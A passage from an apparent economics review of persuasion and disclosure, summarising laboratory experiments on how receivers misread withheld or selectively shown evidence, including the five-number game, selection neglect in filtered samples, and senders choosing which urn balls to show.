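If two senders with opposite aims offer interpretations of the same facts, the receiver adopts the one that fits better. By the limit above, any model that moves the receiver away from the prior has a fit below 1. A model in which the data was inevitable in every state has a fit of 1 and leaves the prior unchanged. Whenever the receiver holds any other belief, one of the senders would prefer the prior and can restore it by offering this better-fitting model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that the only equilibrium belief is therefore the prior, as if the receiver had never seen the data.

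Competition removes the sender's bias but also discards the information in the facts. Pat would go back to 20%, 23 points below the correct 43%, whereas a single broker leaves him 14 points above it. In a trial, jurors who are open to any reading of the evidence would reach the verdict they favored before hearing it, and only facts with a fixed meaning would move them. But if the prosecutor speaks first and the jury absorbs the argument before the defense replies, the jury may convict even though it began by favoring acquittal.

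A rival who tells the truth is at a disadvantage because the true account of a noisy record attributes much of it to chance and therefore fits poorly. In the startup example, an entrepreneur facing an honest critic can still persuade the investor that the next startup has a 99% chance of success. If the critic may use any story that implies the correct chance of 57%, including a false one that fits better, the entrepreneur can persuade the investor of at most a 76% chance.

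Experiments support part of this account. Barron and Fries found that advisers who faced a better-fitting rival story made less biased claims and told stories that fit the evidence better. But the rival stories in that treatment did not come from advisers with opposite incentives, so it doesn't test whether competition keeps the evidence from changing beliefs. Research on political messages is closer to the case of opposite incentives, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that equally strong opposing frames tend to cancel out in that research. But in the bag experiment, people often chose one of two conflicting models instead of taking a position in between, which suggests that rival interpretations can also leave an audience divided.

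Causal claims may be particularly hard to correct. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a sender who chooses which variables to bring to a receiver's attention. If a causal link exists, mentioning one or two carefully picked variables is often enough to convince the receiver of it. But to persuade the receiver that an apparent link is not causal, the sender must disclose every common cause, meaning every factor that influences both variables. To show that a training program did not raise its graduates' wages, for example, a sender might have to account for age, schooling, previous jobs and anything else that affects both enrollment and pay.

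## Laboratory experiments on withheld information

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) recruited 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, to play the five-number game in pairs for money at Harvard Business School. When a sender stayed silent, the message area on the receiver's screen was blank, and the instructions had told everyone what a blank meant. Receivers guessed in steps of one half.

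A receiver earned 110 points for an exact guess and 90 for a guess off by one. A sender earned 110 points if the receiver guessed 5 and 57 if the receiver guessed 3, and lost 29 if the receiver guessed 1. Receivers got a dollar for every 200 or 250 points, so an error of one cost them 10 or 8 cents.

Everyone played 45 rounds, with a new random partner each time. In one arm, 114 people kept the same role throughout and got no feedback on their results. In another, 120 people got a random role each round, also without feedback. The remaining 90 changed roles too, but after each round they saw the true number, the sender's choice, the receiver's guess and their own payoff.

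If unraveling were complete, senders would disclose every number above 1. Across the three arms, senders disclosed more than 90% of 4s and 5s and just over 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11.0% of 1s. The table shows how receivers responded to silence, including in two further groups that Jin and colleagues ran without feedback. The last column gives the value of χ in cursed equilibrium that would produce the average guess, given the average hidden number.

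| Setting | Participants | Average hidden number | Average guess after silence | Overestimate | Implied χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 114 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 120 | 1.80 | 2.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Changing roles, feedback | 90 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Changing roles, no feedback, New York University | 212 | 1.63 | 2.08 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
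| Changing roles, no feedback, numbers 1 to 10 | 84 | 2.62 | 3.42 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

Without feedback, the guesses at Harvard were very close to 2.25, which is what a receiver with χ = 1/2 would guess if senders hid only 1 and 2. But senders also hid some higher numbers, so the correct guess was above 1.5 and receivers were somewhat less naive than χ = 1/2 implies. The error was larger in the ten-number version, though it grew less than the scale did.

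Senders with a 2 had little reason to show it. In the arm with fixed roles, receivers guessed 2.20 on average when they saw a 2 and 2.24 when the sender showed nothing. Senders estimated the second figure quite accurately, answering 2.27 on average when Jin and colleagues asked them about it after the last round.

Receivers knew less about senders. Those with fixed roles thought that senders had disclosed 27% of 2s, when the true figure was 42%, and they also underestimated how often senders disclosed 3s. The mistake about 2s doesn't fit cursedness. A cursed receiver's estimate for any number should lie between the true disclosure rate for that number and the overall rate, which was 66% in this arm, so a cursed receiver would have overestimated the disclosure of 2s. The answers look more like level-k reasoning, in which people misjudge which senders stay silent, although Jin and colleagues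 did not pay participants for accuracy on this question.

### Naivete, confusion and generosity

A receiver can guess too high for reasons unrelated to the sender's silence. Some people misunderstand the game, and others may want to be kind to a sender who would lose money from a guess of 1. Jin and colleagues measured both tendencies in the rounds where senders had shown the number. Receivers who saw a 1 guessed between 1.25 and 1.53 on average, depending on the arm, and those who saw a 5 guessed between 4.71 and 4.97. Guessing below 5 after seeing a 5 costs both players money, so it points to confusion.

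The researchers excluded 14 receivers who got more than three quarters of the disclosed numbers wrong, then estimated how often the others guessed at random or gave up some of their own earnings to help the sender. Random guessing accounted for 11.4% of guesses with fixed roles, 7.8% with changing roles and 4.6% with changing roles and feedback. Generosity affected 3% to 4% of guesses in every arm.

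These rates explain only part of the error in the silent rounds. In the arm with fixed roles, the best guess after silence was about 1.62, slightly below the average hidden number because the payoffs penalized large errors less than a squared-error rule would. Receivers guessed 0.63 higher. Random guesses average 3, so if 11.4% of guesses were random, they would raise the average by about 0.16, and generosity would add less than 0.05. Together they explain about a third of the error, or about half if the five receivers set aside in this arm always guessed at random. Naivete is the most likely explanation for the rest.

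Jin and colleagues support the same conclusion by showing that a model with naivete fits the data far better than one without it, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. In the working-paper version, the model without naivete predicts the same guesses after silence as after disclosure, as if receivers could see the hidden number, so almost any alternative would fit better.

A small additional test also gave evidence against generosity as an explanation. In the New York sessions, 26 participants guessed a hidden number from an earlier round, with a computer standing in for the sender so that no sender gained from a high guess. If generosity had raised the earlier guesses, the new ones should have been lower. They were 0.21 higher, though the difference could easily be chance in such a small group. Risk aversion also explains little, since even a fair amount of caution would raise a receiver's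 best guess only from 1.62 to 1.67.

Jin and colleagues' estimates of naivete are imprecise. They model a receiver's belief as a mixture of the correct belief and the fully naive one, as in cursed equilibrium. The estimated weight on the naive belief is between 4% and 58.6% with fixed roles, between 2.9% and 56.2% with changing roles, and between 0.1% and 14% with feedback. The ranges are wide because receivers could guess only in steps of one half. With fixed roles, 2 is the best guess for any weight between 4% and 58.6%, so a guess of 2 doesn't identify the exact weight.

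Most of the estimates for individual receivers were close to one end of the scale or the other, so the average combines people who inferred almost nothing from silence with people who interpreted it about correctly. But the individual estimates are noisy, and their correlation with the beliefs that people stated afterward was only 0.32.

### Practice, feedback and higher stakes

Receivers who got no feedback improved little over 45 rounds. In the last 15 rounds, they still overestimated hidden numbers by 0.59 with fixed roles and by 0.42 with changing roles. With feedback, the overestimate fell to 0.03. Receivers who learned that they had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time a sender stayed silent. Senders responded by disclosing more, and the average hidden number in the feedback condition fell from 1.90 in the first 15 rounds to 1.46 in the last 15.

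Overall error was about the same with fixed and changing roles, so playing as a sender did not make people noticeably better receivers. The same people could exploit silence in one round and misread it in the next. Jin and colleagues did not test feedback with fixed roles, so it is unclear whether feedback would work as well for people who only ever play as receivers.

General statistics about senders did not help either. After the 45 rounds, the participants who had changed roles saw how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, which was enough to calculate the average hidden number exactly. Their guesses after silence did not improve in the five rounds that followed. Receivers did improve when they learned of their own mistakes right after making them.

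Higher stakes reduced senders' losses more than receivers'. Participants with fixed roles made one more decision for ten times the usual payoff, against a computer that repeated an earlier opponent's choice. Receivers' losses, measured against the best they could have expected to earn, fell from 10.5% to 9.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Senders' losses fell from 5.5% to 3.4%. The stakes were still modest, since a guess that was off by one cost a receiver about 80 cents. The sample was also small, with one guess from each of 57 receivers.

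### Why some experiments come closer to unraveling

Earlier experiments used auctions. In 1989, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey studied "blind bidding", in which cinemas bid for films they have not seen. Sellers knew an item's quality and could reveal it before buyers bid. According to Jin and colleagues, prices and the quality of unrevealed items both unraveled. Benndorf and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, noting that sellers learned to reveal over 16 to 22 rounds but never did so completely. King and Wallin ran similar markets in 1991, including some in which the seller might not know the quality. Unraveling failed more often when sellers were less likely to be informed, as Dye's theory of innocent silence implies.

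In the early auctions, mistakes faded with experience. Learning explains this better than competition does, because an auction awards the item to the highest bidder, who is often the most optimistic, and so does not obviously favor skepticism. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) also attributes the result to learning and compares the early auctions to the feedback arm of Jin and colleagues' experiment, where mistakes also faded with experience.

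In Li and Schipper (2020), *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, 372 students in California played 30 rounds as sellers and buyers, switching roles at random. A seller whose product had a quality from 1 to 4 could name any set of qualities that included the true one. The buyer earned the most by purchasing as many units as the quality level. Li and Schipper counted a round as unraveled if the lowest quality named was the true one and the buyer purchased that number of units. Half of the participants played with four quality levels throughout, and 76% of their rounds unraveled, compared with 12% expected from random choices. The other half first played 15 rounds with two quality levels, of which 73% unraveled, compared with 19% expected from random choices. They then played 15 rounds with four levels, of which 69% unraveled.

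This experiment made skepticism easier in two ways. Buyers could work out the true quality from the payoff they saw after each round. Sellers also had to say something, so a skeptical buyer only had to pick the lowest number on the screen, whereas a receiver who gets no message has to estimate an average. These percentages also include many easy rounds in which the seller stated the exact quality. Buyers almost always responded correctly to exact statements, but as few as 59% bought the skeptical quantity after the vaguest messages.

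Li and Schipper conclude that their participants reasoned through relatively many steps. But they credit each person with the deepest reasoning that could explain a choice, so a lucky guess or a habit of caution counts as deep thought. The group that began with two quality levels did no better with four than the group that had played with four from the start, which suggests that participants learned little about the general principle. Participants who scored higher on Raven's matrices, a visual pattern-completion test, reasoned somewhat more deeply, but the effect was small.

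Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found in 2018 that receivers can also be skeptical when the sender does not simply want the highest guess. They then have to work out which fact a particular sender would want to hide. Benndorf and colleagues attribute the results to players who rule out plainly bad choices step by step without necessarily reaching an equilibrium.

Senders may also disclose too little when a formula replaces the receiver. In a 2015 study by Benndorf and colleagues, only slightly more than half of the workers disclosed, while theory predicted 83%. Describing the game in different words raised disclosure by ten percentage points, still well below the predicted level. Later sessions with human employers also produced too little disclosure. Workers had to pay to disclose and had to anticipate one another's choices, whereas senders in the five-number game only had to predict one receiver's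 guess.

These experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparisons between them are only suggestive. The evidence is strongest for the effect of prompt feedback about one's own errors, because Jin and colleagues compared groups that differed in little else. Costly disclosure and dependence on other senders plausibly explain workers' low disclosure rates, and explicit but vague messages may have helped buyers in California.

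Participants in all these experiments know much more than real audiences usually do. Receivers know which numbers are possible and what the sender wants, and in most designs they also know that the sender has the information. If they guess too high after silence, they are therefore reasoning badly, not missing these facts. A shopper may never notice that a label leaves something out, and so could do worse than a student looking at a blank message box. But the shopper may also know the company's reputation, consult reviews or buy from a better rival. Participants matched anonymously and at random can't use reputation, and undergraduates may judge silence differently from credit analysts or drug regulators. Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work better for qualities that buyers discover quickly, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, than for the fat content of salad dressing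 or the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen.

### When the truth is unflattering

Receivers in these games prefer one answer over another only because they are paid for accuracy, whereas people reading a vague performance review or a doctor's carefully worded letter often hope for a particular answer. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) tested whether people are less skeptical when the skeptical conclusion would be painful to believe.

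The 464 participants in Berlin first solved 15 Raven's matrices, and the experimenters reminded them that such tests often measure intelligence. Half of the participants then played as receivers in ten rounds without feedback. For some receivers, the hidden number was their own rank on the test in a group of five, where 1 was best. For others, it was a rank with no meaning. The senders did not know what the number stood for and could name any range that contained it.

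The experimenters also varied whether senders earned more from high or low guesses. Suppose the sender wants a low guess and writes "between 1 and 3." A skeptical receiver concludes that the number is 3, since a sender with a 1 or a 2 would have named a narrower range. If the number is the receiver's intelligence rank, 3 is the worst rank the message allows. If the sender instead wants a high guess, a skeptical receiver concludes from the same message that the number is 1, the most flattering rank.

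Hagenbach and Saucet score each guess from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fully skeptical guess and 0 is the guess at the opposite end of the range. The loss in the table is the average distance in euros between the guess and the skeptical guess. The game paid between 1 and 5 euros.

| Hidden number | Sender wants | Skeptical reading | Average skepticism | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless rank | High guess | Neutral | 0.64 | €0.95 |
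| Intelligence rank | High guess | Flattering | 0.69 | €0.79 |
| Meaningless rank | Low guess | Neutral | 0.58 | €1.19 |
| Intelligence rank | Low guess | Unflattering | 0.47 | €1.35 |

Receivers were clearly less skeptical when the skeptical reading was unflattering (0.47) than in the neutral case, where the rank meant nothing (0.58). When the skeptical reading was flattering, they were not significantly more skeptical than in the neutral case. A naive reader would guess the middle of the range and score 0.5, so even the neutral groups were only mildly skeptical, and people facing unflattering news showed no skepticism on average.

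Wishful thinking is one explanation. Another is that participants had just taken the test and had some idea of how they did, so a receiver who was confident of having done well and unsure how to read the sender could reasonably guess a good rank. Receivers who expected to rank high were less skeptical of unflattering messages and more skeptical of flattering ones, which fits both explanations.

Hagenbach and Saucet also find that receivers were less skeptical when the skeptical reading was a rank of 4 or 5 than when it was 2 or 3. But the messages that imply a 4 or 5 include all the longest ranges, and people made fewer skeptical guesses as the range grew, so the difficulty of long messages may explain part of this effect. The comparison with meaningless ranks is better evidence because receivers in both groups saw similar messages.

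Ability mattered as well. Receivers who solved more matrices were more skeptical, by about 0.02 for each additional puzzle.

### Hiding one fact and showing another

Most real senders know several things about themselves. A job applicant who describes their technical skills at length and never mentions teamwork invites a comparison between the two. Farina and Leccese expected this contrast to make receivers more suspicious than an omission with nothing to compare it to would.

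The experimenters had 120 students at the University of Maryland play 50 rounds with fixed roles and no feedback. Half of them played the five-number game with whole-number guesses. For the other half, the sender saw two independent numbers from 1 to 5 and could show both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each. Payment depended on one of the two numbers, chosen at random.

Senders disclosed more bad news when they had two numbers, showing 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% when they had only one number. Their disclosure of higher numbers did not change significantly. When they had two numbers, they showed one and hid the other in more than a third of rounds. They hid the higher number in only about one in eight of those rounds.

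Senders expected receivers to guess lower when only one of two numbers was hidden. Farina and Leccese asked them to predict receivers' guesses and paid them for accuracy. Senders with two numbers expected a guess of 1.97 if they hid both and 1.75 if they hid only one. Receivers actually guessed 2.56 when both were hidden and about 2.60 for the missing number when they could see the other one. The hidden numbers averaged 1.91 and 1.83 in these two cases. Receivers in the one-number game guessed 2.25, so the additional information left people further from the truth.

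The receivers' stated beliefs help explain this. After seeing one number, they still thought there was a fair chance that the hidden one was higher, although a sender who wants high guesses would rarely hide the higher of two numbers. They seem to have treated the two disclosure decisions as unrelated, though the same person made both. In the one-number game, they estimated the average hidden number at 1.99. This was closer to the truth than their guesses, so some of the error in their guesses arose after they had formed a belief.

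Senders earned less by showing a 2 than by hiding their number. Receivers guessed 2.15 on average when shown a 2 and 2.58 when the number was hidden.

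## Laboratory experiments on selected evidence

When evidence has been selected, the receiver may see no sign that anything is missing. In several experiments on selection neglect, a computer or other participants filter the evidence, rather than a self-interested sender, and receivers only have to work out what they are not seeing.

### Estimating an average from a filtered sample

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid participants at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, plus a few others if fewer than three were on that side. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

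In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. A participant who started with a 150 and guessed "above" saw only the four high numbers, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, and the correct estimate was (520 + 140) / 6 = 110. A control group saw the same four numbers and a 70 in place of each missing one. The control group's estimates averaged 109.8, while those of participants who saw only the four numbers averaged 119.4.

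Enke places each estimate on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. The 74 participants who saw filtered numbers averaged 0.49 over eight rounds. Because of their mistakes, they could expect to earn €6.33 from these estimates, compared with €10.32 in the control group.

Few participants consistently made a partial correction for the filtering. Enke classified 224 people who saw filtered numbers, including some in two variants of the experiment. Among those with a stable pattern, 87% either corrected for the filtering exactly or ignored it completely. This looks more like a mixture of naive and sophisticated receivers than a population in which everyone is partly cursed. But only 53% of participants had a stable pattern, even though the test required just three matching answers out of eight.

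In one variant, participants first completed six practice rounds and learned the true average after each pair. This did not reduce neglect. Jin and colleagues' receivers did learn from feedback, but they had 45 rounds of a simpler game.

### Why people overlook what they don't see

A cursed person, who knows that two numbers are missing but infers nothing from their absence, would count each as 100 and answer 120 in the round above. Someone who forgets the missing numbers would answer 130. To tell these mistakes apart, Enke showed another 75 participants four numbers chosen at random from a set of eight. The other four therefore averaged 100, and a cursed person would get the right answer. Participants neglected the missing numbers about as much as before, and many averaged only the four they saw, so much of the error comes from forgetting the missing numbers.

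Enke also made the arithmetic harder without making the missing numbers harder to infer. In the simple version, the computer drew from six 70s and six 130s. In the complex version, it drew from six 70s and the numbers 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. In both versions, participants who guessed "above" could be sure that every missing number was a 70. In one round, people with the simple version saw 130 four times, while those with the complex version saw 150, 104, 148 and 114. Neglect averaged 0.13 in the simple version and was between 0.2 and 0.3 higher in the complex one, even though participants spent more time on it. Reducing the draws from six to two lowered neglect. Enke concludes that people who are busy calculating are less likely to think about what is missing.

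The effect of a reminder supports this explanation. Enke told 72 participants, in the instructions and on the decision screen, to pay attention to the numbers that the computer did not show them. Average neglect was 0.30 in this group and 0.50 in a new group without the reminder, and median neglect was 0.10 and 0.50, respectively. Enke estimates that the reminder removed about half of the neglect. Almost 80% of participants answered correctly when asked for the expected average of numbers known to be above 100, or below it, so most could do the necessary calculation. Some neglect remained, so a few people probably also struggled with the logic. Participants also learned from the reminder that the missing numbers mattered, and a sender who wanted to mislead them would not point this out.

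In these experiments, participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) varied this knowledge in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*. Their 186 participants, students in Valencia, each had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten periods, the computer drew five balls with replacement. It showed every red ball, but each blue ball only 10% of the time. Participants then guessed the number of red balls in the urn.

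Someone who knows the rule can ignore the visible blue balls and count how many of the five draws were red, but someone who treats the visible balls as a random sample will badly overestimate the number of red balls in the urn. If the urn has only 10 red balls, five draws produce on average 0.5 visible red balls and 0.45 visible blue ones, so more than half of the visible balls are red.

| What participants knew | Guesses of 60 red balls | Average guess | Participants who won the accuracy prize |
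|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31% | 38 | 55% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not which | 53% | 46 | 47% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 57% | 48 | 39% |

A third of urns should contain 60 red balls, and the average urn should contain about 37. Participants who knew the rule came close to both figures. Participants who were warned that some draws were hidden made guesses that did not differ significantly from those of participants who knew nothing about hidden draws.

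All three groups were about equally confident, and their confidence grew over time. In the two groups that did not know the rule, participants often saw samples that were almost entirely red, though they knew that no urn was more than 60% red. Among participants who did not know the rule, those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to treat the visible balls as a random sample, so their guesses were more inflated. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people treat samples as random when they have no precise rule, even if they understand that samples can be biased. The experiment had only one session per group, so differences between the sessions may have affected the results.

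Many of Enke's participants neglected the selection rule even though they knew it. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that complexity explains why their results differed from his. Participants in their urn task had to count red balls, whereas Enke's had to remember how many numbers were missing, estimate each one and recalculate the average.

Investors rarely know the rule companies use to choose which funds to advertise. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that companies advertise funds whose median performance rank is between the 79th and 100th percentiles. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals responded to advertised returns as if they were representative, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In another experiment, with a large, well-known company, a simple cue about the wider set of funds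 corrected the mistake, although people's skill at statistical reasoning also mattered. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people generally understand selection but tend not to think about the full set the examples came from. The effect of Enke's reminder also supports this conclusion.

### Learning from other people's successes

Evidence can be selective even when nobody is trying to persuade. Someone thinking of opening a restaurant can ask owners how their restaurants did, but can't find out how the restaurants people decided against opening would have done. In 2018 Philippe Jehiel modeled investors who learn only from projects that others chose to fund. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, tested this model with 192 participants in Berlin.

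In one experiment, a project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22. Investing costs €1 and a success pays €3.40, so investing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 29%. Each investor sees one die before deciding. If it shows *s*, the chance of success is (*s*² − *s*) / 200, which is 28% for an 8 and 36% for a 9. Investors should therefore invest only when they see a 9 or a 10.

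Participants played in groups of three, and each member saw a different die. They also saw a record of how often past projects had succeeded for each value of their own die, but only among projects the other two had funded. Those two had invested when their own dice looked good, so the record was too favorable. Suppose the others invest whenever their die shows 6 or more. For projects where the participant's own die showed 6, the record then shows a 30% success rate, when the true chance is 15%. A participant who trusts the record invests and loses 49 cents on average. In Jehiel's equilibrium, all naive investors do this, and their investments keep generating the misleading record.

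Barron and colleagues changed the record in three other versions of the experiment. In one, it included all projects, funded or not. In another, a computer that could see all three dice replaced one group member and funded only successes. In the last, all three members saw the same die, so for any given value of that die, the others' decisions revealed nothing about the hidden dice and the record was accurate. The table shows, for the last five of 20 rounds, the share of die values at which participants were willing to invest.

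| Record of past projects | Correct strategy | Fully naive strategy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Funded projects only | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| Funded projects only, one perfectly informed investor | 20% | 58% | 42% |
| Funded projects only, everyone sees the same die | 20% | 20% | 29% |

Participants invested too often even with an accurate record, perhaps because they enjoyed investing, so the evidence for neglect comes from the differences between groups. These differences follow the order that the naive model predicts but are smaller than it predicts. The perfectly informed computer made the other investors' decisions worse because it added only successes to their record. Knowing how the dice determined success helped a little, since participants without this information invested even more.

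Barron and colleagues then ran a simpler online version with 1,000 participants, who each made one set of investment decisions. Participants also faced the same choices in two lotteries, one with the correct chances of success and the other with the chances a naive reader would take from the record. Comparing choices in the game and the lotteries removes the effects of risk aversion and of a taste for investing. On a scale where 0 means investing as in the naive lottery and 1 means investing as in the correct one, participants in the main version averaged −0.09. They were less naive when projects depended on two dice instead of three, which fits Enke's finding about complexity.

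People may also overlook how other people's decisions affect which outcomes they observe. In Esponda and Vespa (2018), *Endogenous sample selection*, a participant and two computers voted by majority rule for 100 rounds on whether a company should fund a new project or a safe one. The new project paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad, and participants learned which it was only if the company funded it. The computers had useful information about the project's quality in only one of the two treatments.

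For example, suppose that half of new projects are good and each computer is right 80% of the time. If the participant always votes for the new project, the company rejects it only when both computers vote against it, and 73% of the funded projects turn out to be good. But as in Esponda and Vespa's experiment on the color of a ball, the participant's vote matters only when the computers disagree. Their votes then cancel out, leaving a 50% chance that the project is good. Participants who wanted to vote well could look at past rounds in which they had cast the deciding vote.

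Almost no participants did so. They responded to the overall success rate and voted for the new project too often when the computers were informed. They weren't completely naive, since the median participant gave four to five times as much weight to rounds in which their vote had been decisive. But these were only about a third of rounds, so the extra weight had little effect. In the supplement to *Endogenous sample selection* (Esponda and Vespa, 2018), participants whose choices settled would on average give up a safe payment of up to 1.90 for the new project when the computers were uninformed, and up to 2.29 when they were informed.

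### Senders who choose what to show

Farina and colleagues' experiment again included a self-interested sender. They recruited 414 students at Columbia and New York University to play the game with A, B, C and D signals described earlier. The signals were balls from a red urn (the good state) or a yellow one (the bad state), and the sender also saw the urn's color. The receiver stated the chance that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher this number was. The sender held N balls and could show at most K of them. K was 1 or 3, and N was K, 10 or 50, which gives six treatments.

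Participants kept the same role for 30 rounds with changing partners. After every round, both players saw the color of the urn and all the balls the sender had held. Farina and colleagues analyzed only the last 15 rounds, by which point receivers had had at least 15 chances to see what senders left out.

Senders behaved largely as the theory predicts. When they could show every ball they held, they filled about 65% of the available spaces, although they should have filled at least 73%. With 10 or 50 balls, they filled at least 95% and mostly chose the best balls. Across all six treatments, 56% of senders chose the most favorable message in at least 80% of rounds.

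Receivers adjusted too, but not enough. When K was 1, their average guess after an A fell from 0.82 when the sender had only one ball to 0.64 when the sender had 50. If senders had been fully selective, the correct guess would have fallen to 0.50. Real senders were less selective, so Farina and colleagues also calculated the best guess after each message given what senders actually did. By that standard, when K was 1, guesses after equally favorable messages should have been 26 points out of 100 lower with 50 balls than with one, but they were only about 17 points lower. When K was 3, they should have been 43 points lower with 50 balls than with three, but they were only 28 points lower.

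The table gives the average gap between actual and best guesses, in points out of 100. Senders with 10 or 50 balls almost always showed at least one.

| K | N | Gap, all messages | Gap when the sender filled every space | Gap when the sender showed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.7 | 11.6 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 10.0 | 10.1 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | −3.3 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.3 | 4.7 | – |
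| 3 | 50 | 12.1 | 11.3 | – |

Receivers were too optimistic on average in every treatment, although the evidence is weak for K = 3 and N = 10. They made errors of similar size in response to silence and to selected evidence. The one significant difference was that, when K was 3, receivers overestimated silent senders with three balls by more than they overestimated senders who had selected from 10.

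### Why the errors are similar but selection does more harm

Farina and colleagues explain the similarity by assuming that the same share of receivers is naive in every treatment. Suppose a sender with one ball hides it only if it is a D. The correct belief after silence is then 0.18, but a naive receiver stays at 0.50, 32 points too high. If senders also hide a C, the naive receiver's belief is 20 points too high. After an A, a naive receiver says 0.82, which is 22 points too high if the sender picked the best of 10 balls and 32 if the sender picked the best of 50. If a third of receivers were naive and the rest made no mistakes, the average error would be between 7 and 11 points in all these cases, close to receivers' actual average error when K was 1.

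Part of receivers' error after selected evidence may reflect general optimism rather than naivete. When K and N were both 1, the sender had no other balls to choose from, yet receivers still guessed about 5 points too high after seeing a ball.

Selection did more harm than silence because it was much more common. In the treatment with one ball, receivers faced silence in about a third of rounds. When senders had 10 or 50 balls, nearly every message was selected. When K was 3, the average gap in the table does not increase from three balls to 10, but it increases by about 6 points once Farina and colleagues adjust for how favorable the messages were.

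They also measured how much receivers learned, using the correlation between receivers' guesses and the true state. The table compares the theoretical prediction, what a perfect receiver could have learned from the senders' actual messages, and what receivers did learn.

| K | N | Theory | Perfect receiver, actual messages | Actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
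| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

When K was 3, giving senders 50 balls to choose from instead of three reduced what receivers learned from 0.59 to 0.15. The drop when K was 1, from 0.31 to 0.23, was not statistically significant. Giving senders 10 balls instead of three made their messages more informative, as theory predicts, but receivers gained almost nothing from this.

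### Senders who avoid misleading choices

With 50 balls, senders' messages were far more informative than theory predicts. Some senders gave up money to avoid misleading the receiver. Farina and colleagues compared each sender's messages with the most favorable ones available, separately for red and yellow urns, and used an algorithm to sort senders into three groups. The largest group usually chose the best balls whatever the urn's color. A smaller group, which Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, did so only when the urn was red and often showed their worst balls when it was yellow.

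When K was 3, these senders made up 9% of the total with 10 balls and 17% with 50. With 10 balls, they earned an average of 32 points per round, compared with 60 for the selective group. With 50 balls, they earned 51, compared with 65. They were probably not confused, because they chose their best balls when the urn was red. Farina and colleagues did not observe their motive directly, so it has to be inferred from their choices.

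Honest senders also make selective senders more believable. Suppose every sender has 50 balls and can show one. If 17% of senders show a D when the urn is yellow and everyone else always shows an A, a receiver who sees an A should raise the probability that the urn is not yellow from 0.50 to 1 / (1 + 0.83), or 0.55.

### Would mandatory disclosure help?

In the five-number game, requiring senders to show their number solves the problem completely. Farina and colleagues doubt that requiring senders to show exactly K balls would help much, because senders who had more balls than they could show already filled nearly every space.

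The rule has more effect when senders can show everything, but it also stops deception-averse senders from hiding misleading evidence. For example, such a sender who draws an A from a yellow urn may stay silent to avoid giving a false impression, but the rule would force them to show the A. This cannot happen in the five-number game, because the number is the whole truth, while a ball is only a clue to the urn's color. Farina and colleagues calculate that the rule would slightly reduce the information in senders' messages, from 0.46 to 0.44 with one ball and from 0.73 to 0.69 with three.

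Receivers might gain because they would no longer have to interpret silence. Farina and colleagues simulated the treatment with one ball, using the observed mix of senders, 18% of whom were deception-averse. The correlation between guesses and the state stayed at 0.32 if receivers responded to each ball as before, and rose to 0.34 if their guesses became correct on average. The benefit would shrink as the share of deception-averse senders grew.

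Farina and colleagues also discuss ways to limit selection. A recruiter could require applicants to report on particular parts of their work experience, which leaves them less to choose from. In the experiment, when K was 3, reducing the number of balls from 50 to 10 would help a great deal, but reducing it from 10 to 3 would make senders' messages less informative. Regulators can also require a summary of all the evidence, such as a nutrition label, though a summary loses detail and someone has to check it.

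Another option is to require more evidence, such as two letters of recommendation instead of one. Farina and colleagues write that this always helps receivers, unless limited attention is the reason senders show so little. Their data are less clear. With 10 balls, receivers learned much more when senders could show three instead of one. With 50 balls, most senders had enough As to fill all three spaces, so receivers learned slightly less, although this difference could be due to chance.

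## Field evidence on what audiences infer from missing disclosures

Researchers who study real markets often see only that a seller stayed silent, which shows that sellers hide information but not that buyers are misled.

In the five-number game, senders with 1 and 2 might stay silent because they lose half a point by showing their number or because receivers have χ = 1/2. On average, receivers guess correctly in the first case and 0.75 too high in the second, but a researcher who sees only which senders stay silent can't tell the two cases apart.

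Besides cost, Jin and colleagues list several innocent explanations for a missing disclosure that they wanted their experiment to exclude. A firm may avoid collecting information so that nobody can ask for it later, or keep quiet about a health risk for fear of lawsuits. A firm with good news this year may withhold it because silence would be harder to explain next year if the news turned bad. Good sellers may stay silent to look confident, and buyers may not know that a disclosure scheme exists.

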